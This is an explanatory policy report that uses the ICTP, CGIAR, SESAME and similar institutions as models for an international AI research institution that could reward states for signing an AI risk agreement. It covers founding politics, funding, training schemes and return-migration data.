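# ICTP, CGIAR and Other Shared Science Institutions as Models for an International AI Institution

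## What shared science institutions do and what an AI risk bargain is

A shared science institution is a research or training centre that several countries fund and use together, usually because most of them could not afford the work alone. The Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, Italy, has given scientists from developing countries a place to study and do research since 1964. CGIAR, which began in 1971 as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, is a network of centres that breed crops and study farming, chiefly for poorer countries. Richer countries also share institutions, such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which runs machines on a scale no member could have reached alone.

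Since 2018, researchers and policymakers have proposed similar institutions for artificial intelligence, generally for one of two reasons. Some care mainly about development, because most countries have little part in AI research and a shared institute might give them one. Others care mainly about safety and want an international agreement that limits dangerous AI. They expect countries without leading AI companies to ask what they would get for signing, and they think a share in the research could be the answer. An institution could succeed at spreading AI research without making any government more likely to sign such an agreement.

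### Scientific capacity

Scientific capacity is a country's lasting ability to do and use research. It consists of trained people, working institutions, equipment and money. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building Scientific Sovereignty* (2025) uses a more political term, scientific sovereignty, for a nation's ability to shape and sustain its own research agenda. The paper focuses on low- and middle-income countries, which are home to 85% of the world's people.

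A shortage of any one part can waste the others. A machine-learning researcher who finishes a doctorate abroad might return home to a university post with a heavy teaching load, no computing cluster and no budget for one. The nearest colleague working on the same problem may be in another country, and in a fast-moving field, two or three years without experiments or conversation can put a person out of date. The researcher can then give up research or leave again. Economists use the term "brain drain" for the lasting departure of trained people from the countries that need them. Abdus Salam, the ICTP's founder, experienced this isolation during his years in Pakistan.

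So a scholarship alone supplies only one of the four parts, and long-established institutions try to supply some of the others. One aim listed on ICTP's *Institutional Partners* page is to link scientists in disadvantaged regions until they reach a "critical mass", meaning enough people in a field to keep one another working. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB), also in Trieste, offers research grants. Its 2026 call, as summarised by the grants website fundsforNGOs, includes a category for early-career scientists who have recently returned after at least two years abroad. Under the call, applicants should leave their own salaries and their institution's overheads out of the budget, so a grant helps a returning scientist much more if their university can pay their salary and keep the laboratory running.

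Equipment has running costs as well as a purchase price. Several Middle Eastern governments share SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan. Chris Llewellyn Smith, the British physicist who presided over its council, wrote that the members had joined with no obligation to pay for building the main machine, which many could not afford. He reported that many still found it very hard to pay their rising share of the operating costs.

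### Five institutions

| Institution | Purpose | Founding year | Location | Main payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICTP | Research and training in physics and mathematics, mainly for scientists from developing countries | 1964 | Trieste, Italy | Italy |
| CGIAR | Crop and farming research for developing countries | 1971 | Centres on several continents | Donor governments, foundations and development banks |
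| CERN | Particle physics with very costly shared machines | 1954 | Near Geneva, on the Swiss–French border | Member states |
| SESAME | Intense light beams for studying materials, in a laboratory common to Middle Eastern countries | 2002 (UNESCO approval); opened 2017 | Allan, Jordan | Members for running costs; a few governments and the EU for construction |
| ICGEB | Research and training in genetics and biotechnology for developing countries | 1983 (as a UN project); autonomous since 1994 | Trieste, New Delhi and Cape Town | Member states and host countries |

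The last column matters most to a designer, and an institution's formal status is a poor guide to it. The ICTP formally belongs to Italy, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation UNESCO, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. ICTP's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* put Italy's core contribution at €20.6 million, the IAEA's at €2.3 million and UNESCO's at €0.7 million. So although the centre's staff, visitors and governance are international, one rich country paid about 87% of its core budget. Italy also gave €6 million for major maintenance that year and provided the buildings rent-free, which was worth about €1.2 million.

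ICGEB spreads the cost more widely. It started as a project of the UN Industrial Development Organization, and ICGEB (2017) dates its first operations to 1987. Under ICGEB's *Financial Regulations* (2015), the regular budget comes mainly from assessed contributions, which each member owes according to an agreed scale, and from regular payments by the host countries. The Italian Embassy in Pretoria counted 69 member states in May 2026 (*Italy participates in the ICGEB Governing Board*, 2026).

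The five also differ greatly in size and in how long they took to build. CGIAR has close to 9,000 staff, according to its page *Our Centers across the world*. SESAME is a single synchrotron, a machine in which electrons travelling round a ring give off beams that researchers use to examine materials in fine detail. UNESCO's executive board approved the project in May 2002 and the laboratory opened in May 2017, according to IYBSSD 2022's *The first synchrotron light source in the Middle East and neighbouring countries*. By then it had cost about $90 million, according to World Nuclear News's *Jordan inaugurates region's first synchrotron*. A synchrotron could take fifteen years to open because the science it serves would still be there, but an AI institution that took as long would open into a different field from the one its founders had planned for.

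### Compute, frontier models and open-weight models

Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. It is a running cost as well as an upfront one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how developers now improve a model's answers by letting it use more compute while it works on a question. A shared institution that trained a model, or obtained one from a company, would still have to pay for compute every time a member's scientists used it.

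A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions. Some governments use the amount of computation that went into training. The wording from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also goes by capability, without a fixed threshold, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology. A charter that promises "access to frontier models" therefore needs a rule for replacing those models, since they will soon be out of date.

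An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. A developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. Users also need chips to run a large model and people to adapt it to local needs. Open-weight models have been around for years, but AI use remains very uneven. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

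### The bargain

An AI risk bargain is an international agreement in which states accept limits or inspection on dangerous AI development. One example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft calls for the major governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would leave much of the detail to later arrangements, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to work out inspections with the IAEA.

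The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no AI risk bargain yet. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) described these as useful steps but no breakthrough. In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that both leaders wanted people to stay in control of major military decisions, but neither government explained how that would work. The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary pledge by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and it does not bind any state (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

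In its simplest form the bargain is that some states accept limits on AI and receive a benefit in return. The benefit is an inducement if it makes joining and keeping the agreement worth more to a state than staying out. Put as a rough inequality, a government has reason to sign when

S + B > L

where S is the extra safety that its own signature brings, B is the benefit it gets only as a member, and L is what it gives up by accepting the limits. S is easy to overstate. If the other states hold back, a country outside the agreement is safer too, so only the difference that its own membership makes belongs in the sum. For a small country that difference may be close to nothing. L may also be small, at least today, if the country has no company near the frontier. In that case a modest B might be enough. For a leading AI power L is enormous, and no training institute could make up for it. Such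 a state will sign because it fears the risk, or because its rival signs too.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats reducing risk as the main motive for an agreement and shared AI resources as an additional attraction for states that are not at the forefront. It also reports a suggestion that sharing could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. This is plausible, but it would make the benefit look like a way for those states to sell their products. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the incentive to sign may depend sensitively on how far the leading state is ahead of the next one, and that governments may differ in how strongly they believe in the risks and benefits. The paper assumes signatories that fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war, so shared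 benefits would have to provide more of the incentive for governments that fear it less.

Smaller states matter even if the danger comes from a few companies in two countries. A country with no AI company of its own could still offer land, power and light regulation to a developer that wants to escape limits elsewhere.

### What an institution could offer

"A share in AI research" can mean training, access to equipment, or a share in the products. Most of the older institutions specialise in one of these.

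The ICTP mainly provides training. It runs a two-year master's programme in medical physics with the IAEA and the University of Trieste, and ICTP counted 122 graduates from 58 countries. It also takes part in a school on nuclear security that teaches professionals from developing countries what international rules require of them. A comparable AI school could reward governments for signing a risk agreement and also help them carry it out.

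CERN and SESAME offer equipment, along with the training people need to run it. The IAEA trained 66 scientific and technical fellows for SESAME, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. In AI, the equivalent would be compute and probably also access to the leading companies' models. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argued that a "CERN for AI" working on safety would need both. The institution's own data centres could help researchers from countries short of computing power, but it would be unlikely to control the most capable models and would depend on companies to let it study them.

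CGIAR's best-known products are improved crop varieties, which farmers can grow without visiting a research centre. The AI counterparts would be models, datasets, tests and finished applications, such as a system that gives farmers advice in their own language.

The three offers also differ in what an institution can do when a state breaks its promise. It cannot take back a physicist's education, but it can cut off access to a data centre the same day. If the state has downloaded a model, the institution can withhold the next version, but the state can keep running the old one. If the institution publishes the weights openly, states that never signed also benefit. The offers that do the most for science in poor countries often give the institution the least leverage over their governments.

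### The decisions a designer faces

A founding group would face the following decisions in roughly this order. The early ones constrain the later ones, and the group will need to revisit some of them.

1. **Sponsor and host.** Who proposes the institution, and which country will house it and keep paying when interest fades?
2. **Training.** How can it train people without encouraging them to emigrate?
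3. **Branches.** Should it open regional centres, and will the host countries pay for them?
4. **Money and governance.** How much of the budget should be pooled, for the institution to spend as it decides, and how much may donors earmark for projects of their own choosing?
5. **National partners.** Will it strengthen universities and public laboratories in member countries, or compete with them for staff and funds?
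6. **Evaluation.** What would count as success, and how much of any gain can the institution claim as its own work?
7. **Shared products.** Who may use what it makes, on what terms, and does anyone owe something in return?
8. **Membership.** Which states may join, with what rights, and what do the poorer ones pay?
9. **Misuse.** AI is dual use, able to serve peaceful and harmful purposes alike, so what should the institution decline to teach or release, and to whom?
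10. **Computing power.** How much compute does the mission really require, and who will pay to replace the chips when they age?

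## Finding a sponsor and a host: how the ICTP was founded

Abdus Salam proposed the ICTP in 1960 and was its first director when it opened in October 1964. He had returned to Pakistan in 1951 after a doctorate at Cambridge, but he was isolated there and emigrated, as scientists in his position usually did. By 1958 he was a professor at Imperial College London. In *The International Center for Theoretical Physics*, Salam (1965) hoped that a place to visit regularly would persuade some physicists from smaller countries "not to become exiles abroad".

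*The tale of two peripheries* (De Greiff, 2002) shows that people in Trieste were looking for an international institution before Salam had one to offer. The city had lost its hinterland with the fall of Austria-Hungary, it lay on the edge of the Iron Curtain, and its young professionals were leaving. In 1957 Paolo Budinich, who ran the university's physics institute, tried to make Trieste the hub of a UNESCO network linking Eastern and Western institutes, but the plan failed because of East–West tension. In June 1960 he held a physics symposium in a seaside park near the city, which Salam attended.

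### From a banquet speech to a vote

That August, at a physics conference in Rochester, New York, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission spoke in favour of a joint East–West facility for high-energy physics. Salam and a few colleagues talked it over afterwards and thought a theory institute under a UN body would be more practical, since theorists don't need an accelerator.

In September Salam went to Vienna with Pakistan's delegation to the General Conference of the IAEA, the yearly meeting of its member states. He argued that nuclear technology had grown out of theoretical physics, and that the agency's fellowships worked badly because governments knew little about the institutes they sent people to. The delegates agreed to a study. Eleven countries abstained, including Britain and Canada, and none voted against. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the study, which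 at that stage required nothing of them.

Budinich moved faster than the agency. A local savings bank put up 100 million lire for the city's candidacy, the mayor formed a committee, and on 14 March 1961 the Italian government formally offered Trieste as the seat. The agency's expert panel met a week later to discuss what the centre should be. Its members were nearly all theoretical physicists close to Salam or Budinich, and they backed the idea unanimously. They also listed what a host city ought to have, including a good physics department, good laboratories and access to computers, but Trieste lacked most of what they listed.

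The IAEA's standing Scientific Advisory Committee, whose members included Isidor Rabi of the United States and Homi Bhabha of India, opposed a permanent centre from the start. It suggested one or two summer schools to test demand, intending to show that nobody needed the centre. Salam, Budinich and Sigvard Eklund, the agency's new director general, turned the suggestion into a trial run for the centre, a seminar in Trieste that lasted almost six weeks in the summer of 1962. It drew some of the best-known particle theorists, and at the end 53 participants signed a letter supporting a centre in Trieste.

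By then the large powers had become less enthusiastic. In March Eklund had asked every member state what it would contribute, and very few replied. The enthusiasts were Greece, Pakistan and Guatemala. But developing countries now had a majority at the General Conference, and in September 1962 Salam appealed to them directly, saying that young scientists in poor countries were as drawn to fundamental science as anyone. With 57 votes in favour and 4 abstentions, the delegates told the agency's board to study "ways and means". The study could still have concluded against founding the centre.

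The board gave provisional approval in June 1963. When the matter returned to the General Conference that autumn, most industrialised countries abstained because they did not want the new states to see them blocking development. The United States focused instead on funding and secured a $55,000 cap on the IAEA's contribution.

### The case against, and what happened

Anyone proposing a shared AI institute will face most of the objections that the Advisory Committee raised to the ICTP. William Penney, the committee's British member, set them out in a January 1963 report, which his colleagues adopted almost unchanged.

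Cost was a major concern. Penney estimated that the centre would need $2.1–2.25 million to set up, including $1 million for a computer that the committee thought essential, and $800,000 a year for general expenses. After Italy's share, the IAEA would have to provide about $1.2 million at the start and $550,000 a year, for a centre that would hold no more than 80 theorists. According to *ICTP in Trieste* (Hamende, 1987), an article by an officer of the centre, the actual opening budget was $355,000. Italy gave $278,000, UNESCO gave $22,000 for fellowships, and the IAEA gave $55,000, a tenth of the yearly sum Penney had estimated for it.

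The founders managed this partly by using temporary offices in the city until Italy's new building was ready in 1968. A second expert panel had also advised in 1963 that the centre could get by on 20 to 30 hours of computing a week. An AI institute will find it much harder to economise on computing. With so thin a budget, the centre relied on outside grants from the Ford Foundation, the UN Development Programme and Sweden, which Hamende describes as "crucial for the survival of the Centre" in its early years. Penney overestimated what the centre needed to open, but his estimate was closer to what it needed to run securely.

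The committee said fellowships and summer schools would be cheaper than a centre, but nobody ever ran the comparison. Hamende's figures show that a month of one scientist's time at the centre cost about $2,900 in 1970 and $2,800 in 1986, after adjustment for inflation, while the number of such months more than quadrupled. They don't show whether the alternative would have cost less. Fellowships also need willing hosts. When Eklund asked around in 1962, Princeton was open to nominations, but CERN replied that it "would hardly be able to contribute".

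The committee also predicted that leading scientists would not leave their own institutions for a year or more, except perhaps a few sympathetic ones at the beginning. This was largely right. Hamende's table for 1986 implies that visitors from industrialised countries stayed about two weeks on average, and visitors from developing countries about six. But the committee did not foresee that two weeks could be enough. Well-known physicists came to lecture, and younger ones came to meet them.

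Penney also complained in his report that high-energy theory had no near-term use for poor countries, and that subjects such as fluid mechanics, solid-state physics and computing would serve them better. The centre's later programme suggests that he had a point. The centre added solid-state physics in 1967, and later mathematics and the physics of the oceans and atmosphere.

Rabi made the harshest prediction, and it took decades to prove him wrong. As Budinich remembered it, Rabi said that a centre for underdeveloped countries "will be an underdeveloped centre". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, wrote in 1965 that the ICTP had become a leading institution in under a year, but he sat on its Scientific Council. De Greiff (2006) writes in *The Politics of Noncooperation* that in the centre's first fifteen years, physicists saw it as a development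 project more than a mainstream research school. *Evaluation of the Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP)* (Perez, Blas and colleagues, 2024) rates its research as comparable to that of top universities. UNESCO commissioned that evaluation, though it draws on grants, publications and citations as well as interviews.

### Why Trieste beat Copenhagen

Italy offered a site in Trieste, Denmark in Copenhagen, Pakistan in Lahore and Turkey in Ankara. Pakistan and Turkey could not match the money the European governments offered, and Salam wanted the centre to be in Europe, at least in its early years. De Greiff suspects that Pakistan may have bid mainly to push the European offers up.

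Copenhagen was the better choice scientifically. It had Niels Bohr's institute, one of the most famous in theoretical physics, and a computer that the institute's staff already used. The Danes offered $800,000, but the scale of the plan worried them, and they pressed Eklund for a "modest" institute tied closely to Bohr's. Italy offered about $1 million for the buildings and, by 1963, $250,000 a year. It also added six new posts in theoretical physics at the University of Trieste. The 1963 panel concluded that Copenhagen had the better theoretical environment and Trieste the better financial commitment, and the agency chose Trieste for the funding.

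Italy had reasons to fund the centre whether or not the physics went well. Its government wanted a civil nuclear industry, friends among the new states, and the standing of a donor country, while local politicians wanted roads. The day after the board's approval, Budinich told the press that the centre would need a proper airport, a motorway and a double-track railway. Many years later Giulio Andreotti, then prime minister, defended the centre to his foreign minister by arguing that Italy had to spend its development funds on the Third World anyway, and that this way much of the money went to Trieste.

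Britain and France opposed the proposed centre because they already had strong institutes and their own networks in former colonies, and saw nothing to gain. A French official told his Italian counterpart that things would be different if Italy paid most of the bill. The Soviet government disliked a site in Western Europe and wanted no intermediary in its dealings with the Americans. India, which had the largest scientific community in the developing world, lobbied against a project that its rival Pakistan had proposed. Early support came from Italy, Japan and West Germany, which had lost the Second World War and wanted to rebuild their scientific links.

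The most likely sponsor for a shared AI institute may therefore be a rich country that is not a leader in AI and wants to revive one of its regions and build its reputation. The position of the United States and China is roughly similar to that of Britain and France in 1962, but more extreme.

### The boycott of 1974–76

In 1970 UNESCO became a full partner in running the ICTP. In November 1974 UNESCO's member states voted to withhold aid from Israel, condemned Israel's treatment of cultural life in the occupied territories, and kept Israel out of the organization's European regional group. Although the ICTP had no say in these decisions, American and Israeli scientists began to refuse invitations to Trieste.

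De Greiff recounts that the boycott disrupted the whole 1975 programme. Mathematicians resigned from a course they had agreed to organise. The main speaker of a solid-state physics course, who was due to give fifteen lectures, withdrew a few weeks before it began. Fifteen physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center signed a memo against presenting the center's results at a UNESCO institute, and a conference on newly discovered particles had to be called off. No other event was cancelled outright, but this cancellation came at a bad time, during a revolution in Salam's own field.

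Most European scientists kept coming to the centre. In *No boycott for Trieste* (1976), a letter in *Physics Today*, several prominent physicists agreed with the criticism of UNESCO but called the boycott unjustified. They warned that a forced break with UNESCO could threaten the centre's existence.

UNESCO was giving about twice as much to the International Council of Scientific Unions, which the boycotters did not boycott. De Greiff concludes that the ICTP was an easy target because an American physicist could stay away from Trieste without hurting his career. He also argues that the boycotters' real grievance was the centre's association with the Third World. Part of his evidence for this motive is a single letter reporting a conversation at a conference, so it is less certain than the fact that they treated the two institutions differently.

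Salam said nothing in public about the resolutions. In private he told UNESCO how much damage they were doing, and used the crisis to ask for more money. In 1976 the member states of the two agencies agreed, raising the IAEA's yearly contribution from $230,000 to $450,000 and UNESCO's from $225,000 to $300,000. UNESCO then lifted its sanctions on Israel, and by 1977 the centre was running normally.

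### Who pays now, and the American withdrawal

| Payer | Opening budget | Share | 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | $278,000 | 78% | $34 million | 91% |
| IAEA | $55,000 | 15% | $3 million | 8% |
| UNESCO | $22,000 | 6% | $0.5 million | 1% |

The 2023 figures come from Perez and colleagues. Italy's $34 million probably includes special money for buildings, since ICTP's accounts show that the regular Italian grant was no higher in 2023 than in 2024.

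UNESCO contributes least but runs the administration. It took over from the IAEA on 1 January 1996, under an agreement that Italy's parliament had ratified a year earlier. Perez and colleagues describe the tie with UNESCO as mainly administrative, in that the centre follows UNESCO's rules on accounts, purchasing and staff, while the centre's scientists decide the programme.

The United States will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). It provides about 8% of UNESCO's total funding, according to a statement by UNESCO's director-general in fundsforNGOs' *U.S. Withdrawal from UNESCO* (2025). If UNESCO cut its contribution to the ICTP by the same share, the ICTP would lose around €55,000 a year, roughly 0.2% of its core funding.

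A serious financial crisis at UNESCO would matter far more to the centre than the loss of the American contribution, because the centre keeps most of its cash in UNESCO's common pool and relies on UNESCO for payroll, legal and computing services. At the end of 2024, UNESCO was the counterparty for 82% of the centre's assets. According to the accounts, this risk is acceptable because UNESCO has plenty of ready money. Losing the American contribution, an 8% cut, is unlikely to cause such a crisis.

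### One committed host or many small payers

The ICTP has been funded in ways close to both arrangements. In 1974 an article in *Nature* described Italy, the IAEA and UNESCO as paying roughly equal shares, and temporary grants from foundations and aid agencies brought in more than either UN body. This was also when people at the centre worried most about its future. A review committee that year found "a feeling of uncertainty" among scientists and staff, and the largest temporary grants were due to end within a few years.

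The ICTP grew with Italian money. Its budget more than quadrupled between 1970 and 1986, after adjusting for inflation, at a time when UN organisations were not supposed to grow at all. Hamende gives much of the credit to the host government.

Relying on a host also carries risks. According to ICTP's timeline, the centre survived the worst cash crisis in its history, in the early 1990s, only because Iran gave it a $3 million bridge loan. Perez and colleagues report that Italian support has stayed constant for 25 years, so inflation has reduced its real value. The other partners cannot make Italy pay more, because decisions on the level of contributions need the consent of each contributor concerned. Italians also hold 22 of the 47 research posts, while scientists from the entire Global South hold 6.

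The centre is now looking for more funders. It launched its first major fundraising campaign in October 2025, and ICTP's *2025: A Year in Review* puts the total at €32.6 million by the end of that year, towards a goal of €60 million. Much of this is for buildings, which private donors are more willing to fund than salaries that recur every year.

The ICTP's history suggests that a founding group should first look for one host willing to cover the core costs, and treat other contributions as a supplement. Many governments would probably never agree to share the costs evenly. 57 countries voted for the study in 1962, but only four offered a site. Small contributors can also cause trouble out of proportion to what they give, as UNESCO did in 1974. But the founders should ask the host for more than Trieste got at the start, when the charter ran for only four years. A longer commitment that rises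 with costs, and a reserve large enough to cover a late payment, would address the two weaknesses that have troubled the ICTP most.

If an AI institution is meant to reward states that sign a risk agreement, those states would have reason to insist on several guarantors, even if one host still paid most of the costs. A government that permanently gives something up in return for a share in research will not want that share to depend on another country's annual budget.

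## Training scientists who stay at home: the ICTP associateship scheme

A well-funded centre can harm the countries it serves if their best scientists train there and never go home. Salam's main safeguard against this was the associateship, which the ICTP has offered since 1964. It entitles a scientist with a post in a developing country to repeated, funded visits to Trieste over several years.

In *The Constant yet Ever-Changing Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics* (Physics Today, 2001), Roederer explains that Salam did not expect better conditions at home to keep young scientists there unless they could also renew their contacts abroad.

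### How an associateship works

The scientist first finds a post at a university at home, which pays the salary, and teaches and supervises students there for most of the year. The ICTP then awards an associateship that lasts several years, so the associate knows from the start that more than one visit is funded. In Trieste the associate has no teaching or administrative duties and can spend a month or two on research with the centre's staff and other visitors. Afterwards the associate goes back to the same job and can return to Trieste a year or two later to continue the work.

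Only researchers who work in a developing country are eligible, so an associate who emigrated would presumably lose the visits. This is a modest incentive to stay. A few weeks a year in Italy can't make up for a much higher salary abroad, and they don't help a scientist whose country has no post for them. The scheme can most help scientists who want to stay but can't keep up with their field from home.

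Under the 1964 terms, an associate could come for one to four months every year. The current terms, listed on ICTP's website, are tighter. An award lasts six years and comes in three grades, according to age at the time of application: Junior (up to 35), Regular (36 to 45) and Senior (46 to 65, for scientists with an international reputation). Junior and Regular associates receive three fares and may spend up to 180 days in Trieste over the six years. ICTP pays the fare only for visits of at least 30 days, which rules out using it for a conference, and no visit may exceed 60 days. Senior associates instead receive a fixed sum, which they can spread over as many visits as they like, within the same 60-day limit.

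A Junior associate today can therefore spend about as much time in Trieste over six years as a 1964 associate would have spent by taking the minimum of one month a year.

The Simons Foundation, an American funder of mathematics and basic science, has paid for some of the associates since 2013. Its *10 Years of Supporting the Advancement of Physicists Worldwide* (2023) counts 71 of them, from 20 countries. They may bring their own students and postdoctoral researchers, so one award can help several people. Yasaman Farzan, a physicist in Tehran, said she could not make the trips without the scheme's money and help with visas. Mouhamed Moustapha Fall, a mathematician in Senegal, used his time in Trieste to study geometric analysis, which nobody taught at home. It became his research field, and in 2022 he won the Ramanujan Prize for young mathematicians from developing countries. The foundation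 chose these cases for an anniversary article, so they show how the scheme can work but may not be typical.

### The Diploma and the "sandwich" doctorate

The ICTP also runs schemes for people earlier in their careers, and these differ in how closely they tie a student to a home institution.

| Scheme | Who it is for | Home institution | Time in Trieste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associateship | Researchers with a PhD and a post in a developing country | Pays the salary throughout | Up to 180 days over six years (Junior and Regular) |
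| STEP | Doctoral students in developing countries | Keeps the student on its own doctoral programme | Up to six months a year during a four-year doctorate |
| Diploma | Graduates preparing for a doctorate | None required during the course | One year |

The Postgraduate Diploma is a year of advanced courses. ICTP says more than 1,000 students have graduated since 1991, and that over 75% of them have earned a doctorate or are working towards one. Staff told Perez and colleagues, who evaluated the centre for UNESCO in 2024, that students use the Diploma to get into prestigious universities. For a student whose country has no good doctoral programme, the Diploma may be the only route into research. But once the student has left for a doctorate in Europe or America, ICTP has little influence over where they settle.

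Students in the Sandwich Training Educational Programme (STEP) alternate between home and Trieste. They keep a supervisor and a university at home, and have a reason to go back every year. STEP depends on a home university that can run a doctorate, so it is least useful where scientific capacity is lowest. An institution that wants to reach the poorest countries probably also needs something like the Diploma, and should expect more students from that programme to emigrate than from one like STEP.

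### Who takes part

Perez and colleagues interviewed staff, partners and funders, held focus groups with students and associates, and analysed 162,549 applications to the ICTP's activities between 2013 and 2023. They also ran a tracer study, a survey asking former students where they are and what they are doing.

About a third of the applications led to participation. The long-term programmes took 1,497 students and scientists from the Global South, and the workshops, conferences and research visits took 53,050 people from all over the world. The second figure seems to be a count of admissions, so a physicist who attended five workshops would probably appear in it five times. It also includes almost 6,000 participants from Italy and about 1,600 from the United States. It is therefore much too high to use as a measure of what the centre does for scientific capacity in poor countries.

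Between 2012 and 2023, 366 scientists took part in the Associates and STEP programmes, or about 30 a year. ICTP's *A Boost for Sub-Saharan Africa Science* (2026) puts the number of associates since 1964 at more than 3,000, or nearly 50 a year. If both figures count people in the same way, the scheme has recently admitted fewer people a year than it used to, even though short visits have become more numerous.

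The places are also unevenly spread. India, Argentina, Iran and Brazil supplied 198 of the 366 scientists, or 54%. Nigeria, with 20, was the only Sub-Saharan African country in the top ten. This is partly because the rules require associates to have a doctorate and a research post, and some countries have few people with either. The ICTP responded with a campaign aimed at the region, and in 2026 it selected 32 scientists from 13 Sub-Saharan countries to start in 2027. So a centre can find more candidates in these countries by looking for them.

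### How many went home

The best-known result of the evaluation is that 64% of former students had returned to their home countries. UNESCO's *Evaluation Insights*, a two-page summary, gives this as the share of all former students surveyed. In the full evaluation, it is the share of those with regular employment, which excludes people who were still studying, almost 80% of whom were outside their home country.

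The numbers of respondents allow a rough correction. 430 people answered the first question about their careers and 266 answered the next one. The second figure seems to be the number with regular jobs, since 266 is 62% of 430, and Perez and colleagues report that 65% of the men and 53% of the women had one. On that reading:

0.64 × 266 ≈ 170 people working in their home country

170 ÷ 430 ≈ 40% of respondents

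Some of the other 164 respondents were also at home. If all of them were studying, a fifth in their own country, that would add about 33 people and raise the share to 47%. Some may have been neither studying nor in regular work, and there is no figure for where those people lived. But on these numbers, a more realistic estimate of the share of respondents at home in June 2024 is 40% to 50%, rather than 64%.

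That return rate is still not final, because someone who finished the Diploma in 2022 would normally have been halfway through a doctorate when the survey went out, and might go home afterwards. A fairer measure would be based on where all of a given year's graduates were five and ten years later.

The survey also missed many people. In the two weeks it was open, 527 of the 1,327 former students in its target group (40%) replied. The ICTP had no up-to-date list of its former students, so the evaluators also relied on publicity, including an appeal on the ICTP website. People who still follow the centre's news were probably more likely to answer, but it is hard to know whether this raised or lowered the measured return rate. A lecturer in Accra may value the link with Trieste more than a former student at a London bank does, but a postdoctoral researcher in Germany may follow the centre just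 as closely as the lecturer.

The survey did not cover associates, so the 64% is not evidence about the associateship scheme. A return rate for associates would mean little anyway, since they must already work in a developing country to qualify. Judging the scheme requires knowing whether they would have emigrated, or given up research, without the visits.

The evaluation's evidence on this comes mainly from focus groups. Associates said that the scheme relieved their isolation and kept them in contact with good research. Senior associates said they used their contacts in Trieste to find support for their own institutions. Perez and colleagues conclude that the scheme works well. They may be right, but people whose visits the scheme pays for are unlikely to be its most critical judges. The senior associates' one complaint was that the ICTP's planning and reporting concentrated on their research.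 They said they had received more help with building up their institutions when an earlier programme for "federated institutes" had money to bring students along.

### A comparison group, targets and follow-up

Perez and colleagues write that the return rate confirms that the ICTP is reducing brain drain. Confirming this would require a comparison with similar people who did not go to Trieste, and the evaluation had none. Many students go home without any such scheme. OECD's *Post-graduation opportunities and possibilities* reports that most international students intend to stay in the country where they study, at least for a while, but only some remain long-term.

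The ICTP already has much of what it would need for a comparison, including records of about 108,000 applications that did not lead to participation. Applicants who narrowly missed a place are likely to resemble those who narrowly got one, and the centre could look up where both groups now work and what they have published. For the associateship, it could check whether unsuccessful applicants were still doing research in their home countries six years later. If nearly all of them were, the scheme would be improving associates' work but not keeping them in their countries.

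An international AI institution would need to decide in advance what counts as success. The ICTP's 2020 strategic plan listed objectives without indicators or deadlines. An evaluation in 2011 had found the centre's data on research and training fragmented and incomplete. In 2024 the centre was still not making systematic use of the reports that associates and STEP students file after their visits, and it had measured the effect on employment of only one programme, the master's in medical physics. The ICTP has accepted a recommendation to follow former students' careers regularly. It also told the evaluators that it planned to study the associateship scheme with UNU-MERIT, the United Nations University's Maastricht institute for the economics of innovation.

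### Emigrants who connect their colleagues

The Colombian government has paid for thousands of students to take doctorates abroad. *From drains to bridges* (Ito, Chavarro Bohorquez and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at UNU-MERIT, examines whether scientists with foreign doctorates helped colleagues who had studied only in Colombia to work with researchers abroad. It traces 19,158 Colombian scientists from 1990 to 2021 through online CVs, scholarship lists and a database of publications.

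United Nations University's *From brain drain to brain bridges* (2025) found that scientists who had stayed in Colombia were 12 percentage points more likely to publish with a foreign co-author if they worked with a colleague who had a foreign doctorate. The link was stronger if that colleague had remained abroad or moved back and forth than if they had come home for good. The likely reason is that people who stay close to the large research centres have more foreign contacts to share.

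The researchers then tested whether the new contacts lasted without the colleague who had made them. When they removed every paper coauthored by the scientist at home, the colleague with the foreign doctorate and the foreign scientist, the increase in foreign collaboration largely disappeared. The scientists at home had formed few new foreign partnerships that did not include the colleague.

A second study, *Local Gains from Global Minds* (Ito, Visentin and colleagues, 2025), examined whether the colleagues at home did better work as a result. It matched scientists who began publishing with a foreign-educated colleague to similar scientists who did not, and compared how the two groups changed. Those with the foreign-educated colleague went on to publish more, including in leading journals, and were cited more often. The gains varied between fields. Matching can account only for differences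 that appear in the data. Ambitious scientists whose careers are about to advance anyway may be more likely to seek out well-connected co-authors, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

These results weaken the idea that a scientist who emigrates is simply lost, and the researchers argue that strict conditions on returning may do more harm than good by cutting useful ties. But a European pilot study of doctorate holders, summarised by CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, found that people who moved to another country for a doctorate tended to settle there. The exception was a tropical disease research programme that explicitly encouraged return. Its graduates did go home, though the programme may attract people who already planned to return.

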